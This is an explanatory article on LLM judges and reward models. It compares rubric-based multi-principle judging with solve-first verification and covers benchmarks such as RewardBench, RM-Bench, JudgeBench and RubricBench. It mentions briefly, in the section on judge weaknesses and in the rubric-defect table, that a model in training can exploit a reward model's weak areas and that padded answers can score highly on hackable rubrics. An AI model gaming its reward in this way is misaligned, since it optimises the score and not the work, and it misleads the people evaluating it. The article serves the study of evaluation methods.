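# Judging by principles or by verification: which method suits LLM judges for subjective preference and for objective correctness

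## What a judge model does and what it is asked to judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually the output of another language model. Given a task and one or more candidate answers, it decides which answer is better or whether an answer is correct. Human judgment remains the traditional standard, but it is slow and expensive to collect at scale. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason LLM judges have spread.

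A judge can assess answers against a list of qualities, such as clarity and accuracy, or it can try to establish which answer is right by solving the task itself or checking the steps of a solution. The choice matters in practice because judges now do several jobs.

In evaluation, a judge compares the outputs of competing models, and its verdicts are used to rank them. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The model that wrote the answers does not change. In training, the judge's decisions are used to adjust another model. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on records of the answers people liked scores a second model's outputs, and an optimizer adjusts the second model to score higher.

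A judge's weaknesses probably matter more in training than in the other uses. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model with nine different reward models and had members of the public vote on the results. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories tended to predict the outcome better than its average score did. The researchers' explanation is that a model in training can exploit any weak area in the judge.

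### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In the pairwise form, the judge receives a task and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, with instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider as many factors as possible, and disregard the answers' length, their order and the assistants' names. The model writes out a comparison and ends with A or B in a fixed format that a program can read. Some judges may also declare a tie.

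In the pointwise form, the judge sees one answer and scores it, for instance from one to five. This takes less work when there are many answers to rank, because the judge reads each one only once, while a pairwise judge has to compare them two at a time. To turn sets of five answers into training data, Zhang and colleagues had their judge compare all ten possible pairs in each set. An answer earned a point for each win. The answer with the most points became the good example, and the one with the fewest became the bad example.

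The pairwise form also has its own weakness, since the order of the answers can sway the verdict. Tan and colleagues report an extreme case in which a small Mistral model with a plain judging prompt chose answer A in 624 of 700 judgments. Neither form is clearly better in general. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had language models either pick the best of four answers or rate each answer alone, and reported the better score for each model.

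### Scores, rationales and verdicts

Many judges output only a number. To build one, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*, developers take a language model and replace the final layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that produces a single score, r, for a task and an answer. They train it on pairs in which people preferred one answer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

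exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

and training raises this probability for the answers that people chose. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such scores ranking a false answer above a true one without showing why. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. Under the formula above, the gap between 4.66 and 4.48 amounts to a 54% chance that the long false answer is better than the true one.

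A generative reward model writes an argument before it decides. Zhang and colleagues define it as a function M:

(rationale, verdict) = M(answer A, answer B | task x)

where the vertical bar means "given". The rationale is the reasoning that the judge writes out, and the verdict is the decision at the end. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the verdict depends on the rationale. The order is essential. PandaLM and JudgeLM, two earlier judges that Tan and colleagues tested, produce their decisions or scores first and their explanations afterwards, so the explanations cannot influence the decisions.

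*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls score-only models opaque because they offer no intermediate steps, and it describes the reasoning of existing generative judges as often superficial. A rationale can improve a verdict only if it contains something relevant to the decision, so researchers have begun to design what goes into it.

### How a judge learns to judge

A prompt alone can turn a general chat model into a judge. To get a better judge, developers often start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example outputs. For a judge, each example contains a task, two answers, and a written rationale that ends in a verdict. Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a pair of answers and the label, had it write a justification for the preferred answer, and added the label at the end. Training then makes the judge assign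 a higher probability to each token of this text, given the tokens before it. About 8,700 examples were enough to prepare some of their models for the next stage. However, they warn that a judge trained only with SFT often overfits to patterns in its examples and generalizes poorly.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), applied to the judge's verdicts. The judge writes several rationales for the same pair, each ending in a verdict, and a program assigns +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. The algorithm then makes the attempts that scored above the rest of their group more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training reinforces whatever style of reasoning tends to produce a match, which may include shortcuts. The word "verifiable" can mislead, because the program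 cannot check whether the label itself is right.

### Preference labels and correctness labels

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes both preference and correctness labels. A preference label records which answer someone liked better, while a correctness label records which answer passed a check, such as comparison with a known answer or program tests.

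The preference labels in PPE come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The set holds 16,038 pairs with votes from 6,120 people. For the correctness labels, Frick and colleagues took five existing tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the same model, marked each answer right or wrong by the test's own procedure, and drew pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In most cases they discarded questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, partly to avoid answers that reach the right choice by a lucky guess and nonsensical reasoning.

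Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's verdict matches the label, but what it measures depends on the kind of label. With correctness labels, it measures how often the judge picks the right answer, and a perfect judge would score 100%. With preference labels, it measures how often the judge predicts a particular user's vote (Frick and colleagues leave out ties). A judge can't reach 100% on preference labels because people who see the same two answers disagree.

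Disagreement among users limits how accurate a judge can be. Suppose that on every item, seven in ten users would prefer one of the answers, and each label is the vote of one user picked at random. The best possible judge always chooses the majority's favorite and scores 70%. More generally, the ceiling is the average size of the majority. Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60% to 70% for older preference test sets for this reason. The best judges that Frick and colleagues tried in 2024 matched about 68% of the Chatbot Arena votes, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether those judges were mediocre or close to the ceiling.

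The noise in single votes averages out. When Frick and colleagues used the same judges' verdicts to rank the 20 models in the data, the best rankings correlated with the voters' ranking at about 0.97. A judge that often fails to predict individual votes may still predict people's overall preferences well.

Correctness labels contain errors too, but more checking can remove them. Tan and colleagues found that an automatic marker had rejected some correct solutions over minor formatting problems, so they had a second model mark the answers and dropped any the two disagreed on.

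The subject of a question does not determine its type of label. The preference set in PPE, for example, includes 2,564 mathematics prompts whose labels are votes. Such votes are a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. Tan and colleagues argue that volunteers short of time cannot reliably check an intricate proof or a piece of code, and may favor the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible.

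### Six benchmarks and their chance scores

Research on judge models relies heavily on six public benchmarks, including PPE. A score on any of them means little unless you know the score expected from random guessing.

RewardBench has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Some items pair a highly rated chat answer with a poorly rated one, and others pair working code with buggy code. Strong models have little room left to improve on it. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 95.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

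Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder by placing one good answer among three bad ones, for 1,865 prompts. How the answers were labeled depends on the subject. A program checks whether answers follow instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. One subset, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Its separate scoring rule rewards a judge for ranking all the right answers above all the wrong ones without strongly favoring some right answers over others.

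Later studies use RewardBench 2 in different ways. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset and keeps four answers per item, so chance is 25%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two answers per item, which raises chance to 50%, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

RM-Bench tests whether style distracts a judge from substance. Each of its about 1,330 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Every right version is compared with every wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the right answer has a plainer style than the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found that a leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

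*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness or harmlessness, then formed more than 18,000 pairs from answers with different scores. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the helpfulness labels 83.8% of the time, more often than the human annotators did. High scores on RMB may therefore partly reflect similarity to GPT-4. The benchmark also includes lists in which a judge must rank one winning answer above each of at least two losing answers.

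JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, GPT-4o. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, the item counts as wrong. Tan and colleagues give chance as 50%, which is right for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order changes. A judge that guesses separately for each order would score about 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. This helps to explain why several judges in their tests scored far below 50%.

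| Benchmark | One item | Source of the label | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | One chosen and one rejected answer | Earlier ratings, known errors, human checks | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | One good and three bad answers | Varies by subject: programs, models, people | 25% (Ties scored separately) |
| RM-Bench | Three right and three wrong versions, nine comparisons | Human checks, program tests, known answers | 50% |
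| RMB | A pair, or a winner and a list of losers | GPT-4 scores | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists |
| PPE | A pair of answers | User votes in one part, tests and known answers in the other | 50% |
| JudgeBench | One correct and one incorrect answer, in both orders | Known answers and program tests | 25% to 50%, depending on how the judge guesses |

Researchers who sort these items into preference and correctness do not always go by how the right answer is determined. *Beyond Length Scaling* counts the instruction-following items of RewardBench 2 as preference tasks, although a program checks the answers. It also counts the chat items of RM-Bench as preference tasks, although their wrong answers contain deliberate factual errors.

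### One question of taste and one of fact

*Beyond Length Scaling* includes a chat example in which a user asks, in Japanese, whether Afghanistan is really a puppet of Pakistan. One answer, in English, describes Pakistan's influence in detail. The other, in Japanese, cautions that "puppet" is too simple a word. The Japanese answer is labeled as the better one. A judge could list what matters in a reply, perhaps its language, nuance and depth, and compare the two on each point. It could instead answer the question itself and pick the reply closer to its own answer.

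One item in RewardBench 2 asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute and scalene. The three wrong answers all call it obtuse, and one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°. A judge could compare the answers for clarity, completeness and accuracy, or it could first solve the problem by noting that every angle is below 90° and no two are equal.

A judge can reach a verdict on either item with either method. The question is whether judges are more accurate when they use principles for preference items like the first and verification for correctness items like the second, and how much accuracy they lose by using the wrong method.

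## Judging by a list of principles

Multi-principle judging splits the question of which answer is better into one question per principle. A person or a model supplies the principles, the judge assesses the answers on each one, and a rule combines the results into a verdict.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write a common version of this as a formula. Each principle k is a yes-or-no test, gk, which equals 1 if answer R to prompt P passes and 0 if it fails. Each test has a weight, wk, of zero or more. The score of an answer is

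f(P, R) = w1·g1(P, R) + w2·g2(P, R) + … + wm·gm(P, R)

and the judge prefers the answer with the higher score. A test that both answers pass adds the same amount to both scores, so it has no effect on the verdict.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small rubric for an email that declines a meeting. It awards two points for declining and proposing another time, two for a greeting and a sign-off, and one for avoiding negative or insulting language. An email that declines and proposes a new time, but has no greeting or sign-off, scores 3. A courteous email that never declines also scores 3. The criteria are clear enough, but with these weights the score doesn't show whether the email declined the meeting.

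### Where the principles come from

The source of principles that takes the least work is a fixed list, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, which the judge applies to every question. Such a list can't include a requirement that matters for only one question.

Experts can instead write a separate list for each question. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and weighted them by importance. These lists are expensive, so researchers often use them as a standard for testing cheaper ones. *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, scores the same answers with expert-written and machine-generated lists and measures how well the resulting rankings agree.

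A language model can also write a new list of principles for each question. DeepSeek-GRM, a family of judges that researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published in April 2025, works this way. Given a question and one or more answers, the judge writes principles suited to them, critiques each answer, and then scores each one. Because it scores answers instead of only naming a winner, it can judge a single answer, a pair or a longer set.

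The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, uses reinforcement learning to reward the judge when its scores agree with the label, but nobody grades the principles themselves. With more computing power, the judge can repeat the process several times with different principles and combine the scores in a vote, while a second model helps decide which attempts count.

Later work has mostly tried to train models more directly to write principles. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes several of these systems. OpenRubrics derives criteria from the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and keeps those consistent with the preference. RubricARM and RubricARROW alternate between training a rubric writer and training a judge. In EvoRubric, one model learns to write both the rubrics and the answers. *Rubrics on Trial* itself skips this training and has untrained models propose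 and compare rubrics for each question.

These systems have improved on DeepSeek-GRM, at least on standard benchmarks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues for *Beyond Length Scaling*, the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM averaged 65.2% across five benchmarks, while RubricRM, an 8-billion-parameter system from the OpenRubrics project, averaged 74.7%. RubricRM was trained on 36,000 examples, compared with more than 1.4 million for DeepSeek-GRM. The two systems start from different base models, so we can't credit the whole difference to the way they obtain principles.

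Generated lists can still be far from what an expert would write. *GenRubric* (2026) measures, on 700 questions, how closely the ranking of answers under a generated rubric correlates with the ranking under an expert's rubric. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and the 8-billion-parameter version of RubricARROW reached 0.22.

### The Breadth-CoT recipe

*Beyond Length Scaling* is the paper that introduced Mix-GRM, a model trained to judge in two styles. Its multi-principle style is Breadth-CoT, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another term for a written rationale. Zhang and colleagues used an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to build the training examples in four steps:

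1. The model judges the same pair of answers at least twice with an ordinary judging prompt. Some randomness in the sampling makes the rationales differ.
2. A language model splits each rationale into units, usually three to five. A unit consists of a principle, a judgment of the answers on that principle, and a sub-verdict naming the better answer.
3. A language model merges the units from all the rationales and removes duplicates. It may not add any new information.
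4. The researchers drop the principles that came up least often.

A list of principles is meant to catch qualities that a single rationale might miss. For the Japanese question about Afghanistan and Pakistan, a judge writing an ordinary rationale praised the English answer's historical detail but overlooked that the user had written in Japanese. The Breadth-CoT rationale had separate principles for language, nuance and cultural sensitivity, and ended with the right verdict.

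The judge that learns from these examples writes the whole list in one pass, averaging 824 tokens, without sampling and merging again for each new question. The recipe has no explicit weights. The judge writes its sub-verdicts and then a final verdict, and can treat one principle as more important than the rest.

Surprisingly, the researchers kept examples whose final verdict contradicted the human label. They found that training worked better with these examples than without them.

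The last step of the recipe, dropping rare principles, assumes that recurring principles are more likely to matter. It worked in the Mix-GRM tests, but a similar assumption failed badly in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026). The researchers generated large pools of criteria for reviewing the documents behind business deals and compared them with rubrics by senior professionals. On four test tasks, the pools contained matches for 87.6% of the professionals' criteria. When the researchers ranked each pool by how closely a criterion resembled its neighbors, which favors recurring ideas, the top 60 criteria covered only 34.9%. A different 60 from the same pool would have covered the full 87.6%.

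In that setting, an important criterion may come up only once because it concerns one clause in one contract. The problem is probably smaller for everyday chat, where a few broad qualities recur. The study is small, and a language model decided which criteria matched. Still, dropping rare principles removes unusual requirements along with noise, because frequency alone doesn't distinguish them.

Karkehabadi and colleagues also compared ways of enlarging the pool of criteria. Searching the documents in a new way, for example by following one company's name across several files, raised coverage of the professionals' criteria by 6 to 10 percentage points. Generating more criteria with the same kind of search added at most 1.5 points.

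### Judging each principle

The judge can assess each principle in a separate request or all of them in one request. Separate requests cost more because six principles and two answers can take twelve requests if the judge also sees only one answer at a time.

The reason to use a separate request for each criterion is the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. A reader who admires an essay's style may also overrate its evidence. Psychologists documented this in human raters a century ago. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the effect, and related findings on LLM judges, as its reason for using one request per criterion in its main tests.

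LLM judges show a halo effect, but it may be no worse than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures the effect as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different traits of an essay after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality. On one set of essays, the median LLM judge had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

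A generative judge that works through its list in a single rationale is especially prone to this problem. An early sub-verdict for answer B can tilt the later ones toward B, so the sub-verdicts are not independent.

### Combining the results

The simplest rule weights every principle equally and counts the results. Many systems instead have a language model assign weights on an arbitrary scale, while others use weights from experts or learn them from preference data.

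All of these are weighted sums, and a weighted sum ignores how one criterion can depend on another. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that real rubrics contain prerequisites, and that a sum can give credit for a criterion whose prerequisite failed. For example, a program that doesn't run could earn points for clear comments.

Even so, the weighted sum helps us work out when a list of principles should beat a single judgment. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that the combined verdict is wrong. Let Y be +1 if answer 1 is truly better and −1 if answer 2 is. Leaving out ties, let Vk be the verdict on principle k, also +1 or −1. The derivation needs two assumptions.

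The first assumption is that every principle has a positive edge, meaning that its verdicts favor the correct answer on average. The average of Vk is +μk when Y is +1 and −μk when Y is −1, where μk > 0. For a verdict that is right with probability p, μ is 2p − 1. A verdict right 65% of the time has an edge of 0.3, a coin toss has an edge of zero, and a verdict right 40% of the time has an edge of −0.2, which breaks the assumption.

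The second is bounded correlation. The part of a verdict that the truth does not explain is Zk = Vk − μk·Y. These errors must have limited variance, and the correlation between any two of them must be at most some ρ < 1, so two principles may sometimes go wrong together but may not duplicate each other.

Under these assumptions,

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ · (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w·μ is the weighted sum of the edges, Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, and wᵀΣw is the variance of their weighted sum. If that variance depends on which answer is truly better, the larger value applies. A new principle lowers the limit if it adds more to the combined edge than to the combined error.

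If all m principles have the same weight, edge, error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the limit becomes

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−m·μ² / (2σ²·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

With no correlation, the limit keeps falling toward zero as the list grows.

#### A majority of five

The limit is loose, so an exact example gives a better sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a judge uses five principles with equal weights and follows the majority. The verdict on each is right 65% of the time, and the errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of the five verdicts are right, which has the probability

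10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

Five mediocre principles together are right about 76% of the time, and fifteen of them would be right about 89% of the time. (For the five, the formula above gives an upper limit of 80% on the chance of error if σ² is 1. The true chance is about 24%. The formula is more useful for seeing what helps than for predicting accuracy.)

If each verdict is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that a majority of five is right about 32% of the time and a majority of fifteen about 21%. A majority magnifies whatever tendency the principles have, so a longer list makes a judge worse if the principles tend to favor the wrong answer.

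Correlation weakens the effect in both directions. If all five verdicts always agree, the majority is no more accurate than one principle, at 65%. If the five verdicts are copies of a single verdict on 30% of pairs and independent on the rest, the correlation is 0.3 and the majority is right about 73% of the time.

Correlation also limits how much a longer list can help. In the formula for equal principles, m principles with correlation ρ are worth m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, five principles are worth 2.3 independent ones, fifty are worth 3.2, and no list is worth more than 3.3. If sub-verdicts on pairs of answers were as correlated as the median LLM judges' essay scores (0.19 to 0.37), any list would be worth at most roughly three to five independent principles. This comparison is rough because essay scores and pairwise verdicts are different things.

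### Why more principles can hurt

The positive-edge assumption is most likely to fail when the worse answer looks better. Suppose a judge has three principles about substance, each right 65% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 72% of the time. The judge then adds two principles about presentation, such as thoroughness and organization, on a set of questions where the wrong answers tend to be longer and tidier. If each new principle is right 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 60%, below the 65% from a single substance principle. If the two new principles always agree because both favor longer answers, accuracy falls to 55%.

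One case in *Beyond Length Scaling* fits this pattern. A multiple-choice chemistry question asks which reaction is most likely to occur. One answer correctly picks the reaction of zinc with silver nitrate. The other discusses all the options at length and picks a reaction in which magnesium displaces potassium, which is wrong because potassium is more reactive. The Breadth-CoT judge used principles such as "comprehensive option analysis" and "informative detail". The longer answer did better on both, and the judge chose it. Those two principles are nearly the same, so the judge in effect counted one principle twice, and neither tests the chemistry.

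Whether a principle predicts a label better than chance depends on what the label records. People who vote on chat answers may prefer detailed, well-organized ones, so a principle about detail can help predict their votes. When the label records which answer is correct, the same principle can lead a judge to the wrong answer. This difference is the best statistical argument for using principles on matters of taste.

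But a poor list can hurt there too. Shen and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining a list, using GPT-4o as the judge. They tested it on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on correctness, and on the human votes in PPE.

| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|
| No list of principles | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| List written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| List written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
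| Refined list, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined list, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Judging by a list written from the question alone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 12 points on both benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B's score fell by 16 points on JudgeBench and 10 on the votes.

The refined lists come from a procedure the researchers call Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A model first writes criteria with eight sample answers in view. If more than two of the eight pass a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because it is too broad to separate good answers from each other. One filter then removes duplicates, and a second removes any criterion that favors a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The second filter is a stand-in for the positive-edge assumption. The researchers warn that it can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, since the stronger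 model may not be better at those. The loop stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the procedure expanded the average list from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The final step adjusts the weights for correlation. The ideal weights depend on each criterion's edge, which can't be measured without labels. Shen and colleagues instead estimate the correlations between criteria, which only requires counting how often answers pass or fail them together, and give overlapping criteria less weight. The table suggests that this adds 2 or 3 points to an already good list, and that most of the gain comes from the choice of criteria.

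The largest gain came on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, so principles seem to have helped more with correctness than with preference. But the sample answers may explain much of this. Half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, the best score on JudgeBench was only 62.3%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing different styles of reasoning. It also seems likely that Gemini often solved the problem, and that GPT-4o turned parts of the solution into criteria. If so, the list was partly a way of passing Gemini's solution to the judge.

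### Human-written and generated principles on RubricBench

When judging by multiple principles gives a poor result, the list may be bad or the judge may have applied it badly. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. It shares some authors with *Beyond Length Scaling*.

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. About 37% are general chat, 24% are programming, 24% are science, and the rest are instruction following or safety. The researchers kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways. The instruction might contain several requirements, including unstated ones. The worse answer might be better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times longer, or the reasoning might contain errors that a reader couldn't detect from the final answer alone.

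For each instruction, two annotators wrote lists of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them. Most lists have four to six criteria. The criteria include requirements the user didn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

The researchers then had the same models judge the pairs with no list, with a list they wrote themselves, and with the human list.

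| Judge | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generated lists helped every model, usually by a few points. Human lists added another 22 to 28 points. The gap between the two was about as large for the strongest models tested as for the weakest, so these judges could apply good principles much better than write them.

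The scores in the first column are low partly because the researchers looked for pairs that mislead judges. A judge that follows appearances should therefore score below 50%. The benchmark shows what can go wrong on hard cases, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

Generating more criteria did not close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. With human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% using two and 85.3% using eight. This is roughly the expected statistical effect of combining criteria if the human ones are better than chance and many of the generated ones aren't.

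Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated lists with the human ones. Five systems for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call this a "hallucination rate", which seems too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if no annotator thought of it. But irrelevant criteria do dilute the relevant ones. The difference in scores between generated and human lists was widest for safety questions. On these, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% using lists from one of the systems and 91.3% using human lists, which specified when the answer should be a refusal.

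A plausible list of principles can reverse a verdict. In one item, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The human criteria require the answer to notice the missing information, avoid calculating from a guess, and ask for the rate, so the first answer wins. The generated criteria cover the accuracy of the calculation but not whether the answer should have calculated anything, so the first answer fails because it contains no number, and the second wins.

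#### Learning which criteria separate answers

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to models listing the qualities of a good answer in general, such as clarity and completeness. Two strong answers will often both meet these criteria. A useful list contains criteria that one of them fails, such as whether it includes a necessary safety warning.

Their system learns such criteria from about 36,600 examples of human preferences. A model looks at a preferred and a rejected answer and proposes criteria that tell them apart. The system adds these to a shared bank and learns how much weight to give each criterion and which kinds of question it suits. It then repeats the process on the pairs it still gets wrong or nearly wrong, and on new, deliberately deceptive answers. For each new question, it selects six criteria before the judge sees any answer.

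With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this raised accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% with self-written lists to 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human lists. On safety, accuracy was still lower than with human lists, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

This result weakens the idea that good principles have to come from people who study each question, but the preference data still reflects human judgment. The training examples also come from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples that shared text with the test items, but the two sets probably still have similar questions and labeling standards. The system might do less well on preferences from a different source.

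#### Errors that remain with a good list

Even with human-written lists, the best judges on RubricBench scored about 85%. Some of the remaining 15% is probably real disagreement about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues also found that judges made four kinds of error when applying the criteria.

Some judges treated a strict requirement as optional. In one case, the list required complete replacement code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide it, then chose B for its better explanation. Other judges changed the importance of the criteria, for instance by counting how many each answer met when one failure should have been decisive.

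In a third error, both answers passed every test and the list gave no way to break the tie, so the judge invented a new criterion. In the fourth, the judge was reluctant to reject an answer, or to favor one that declined an impossible task. Clearer rules for ties and strict requirements might prevent some of these errors, but the formula at the start of this section includes neither. In a weighted sum, enough small merits can outweigh any failure unless the failed criterion has a very large weight.

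### Common defects in rubrics

Aich and colleagues catalogue more systematically what can be wrong with a list. They had experts criticize 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. A language model grouped the criticisms into possible types of defect, and the experts revised these over four rounds, ending with nine types.

| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The wording leaves the standard to the grader's taste | Ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
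| Ungrounded verification | The grader has to check facts without an answer key or a procedure | Ten points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Bundled criteria | One item covers several requirements, with no rule for partial credit | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the user asked for | The user wants 200 words and a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
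| Rigidity | The rubric is stricter than the request | Points only for one particular Python library, when others would work |
| Redundancy | Several items measure the same thing | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackability | An answer can score highly through padding | Points for ten pros and ten cons, with no check that they are relevant |
| Misalignment | The rubric measures the wrong thing | Points for academic citations in a haiku about winter |
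| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items can outweigh the main one | A memo earns five points for its filename and one for the recommendation it exists to make |

Most of these problems correspond to a term in the error limit. Redundant items raise the correlation between principles, misaligned and hackable items can have a negative edge, and vague or ungrounded items make the errors larger. In the memo example, the full rubric also gives five points each for headings and for one figure, so an otherwise perfect memo without the recommendation would still score 15 out of 16.

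These defects are hard for a model to spot by reading. The researchers took 60 rubrics written by human experts and damaged them, one defect at a time, using eight of the nine types. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the defect, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases. It classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier did better, identifying 75.0% of the defects from 17 measurements, such as how many criteria a panel considered essential and how similar the criteria were to each other. However, the classifier had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with the original.

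The ninth defect, miscalibrated weighting, appeared in the experts' rubrics even without tampering. For 48 of the 60, Aich and colleagues could compare the weight of each criterion with how essential the panel considered it. In 10 of the 48, the less essential criteria tended to get more points, and the average correlation across all 48 was only about 0.2. However, the panel consisted of GPT-5.5 playing five different specialists for each task, so some of the disagreement may reflect the model's mistakes about what matters in a profession rather than the experts' mistakes about weights.

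## Solving the problem before judging the answers

In solve-first judging, the judge works out its own answer to the task and uses it as an answer key for the candidates. For example, a judge can't apply a rubric that awards points for correct totals on 30 invoices unless it knows the totals, so it first calculates them.

### Reference-guided judging

The method dates from one of the first systematic studies of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics, and had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to them. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 made elementary mistakes when judging mathematics, approving wrong answers to problems it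 could solve when asked separately.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions. Two weak models had answered each question, and GPT-4 judged the answers in both orders, which made 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment failed if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. The ordinary prompt failed 14 times. A prompt that told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading failed 6 times, and in many cases GPT-4's own solution repeated the exact mistake in the answers it was judging. Splitting the work into two requests worked best, with 3 failures. GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the candidate answers, and the researchers then put its solution into the judging prompt as a reference answer.

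With only ten questions, the difference between 3 failures and 6 could be due to chance. But a plausible cause of the copied mistakes is that a solution written below a wrong answer depends partly on that answer, just as a verdict depends on the rationale before it.

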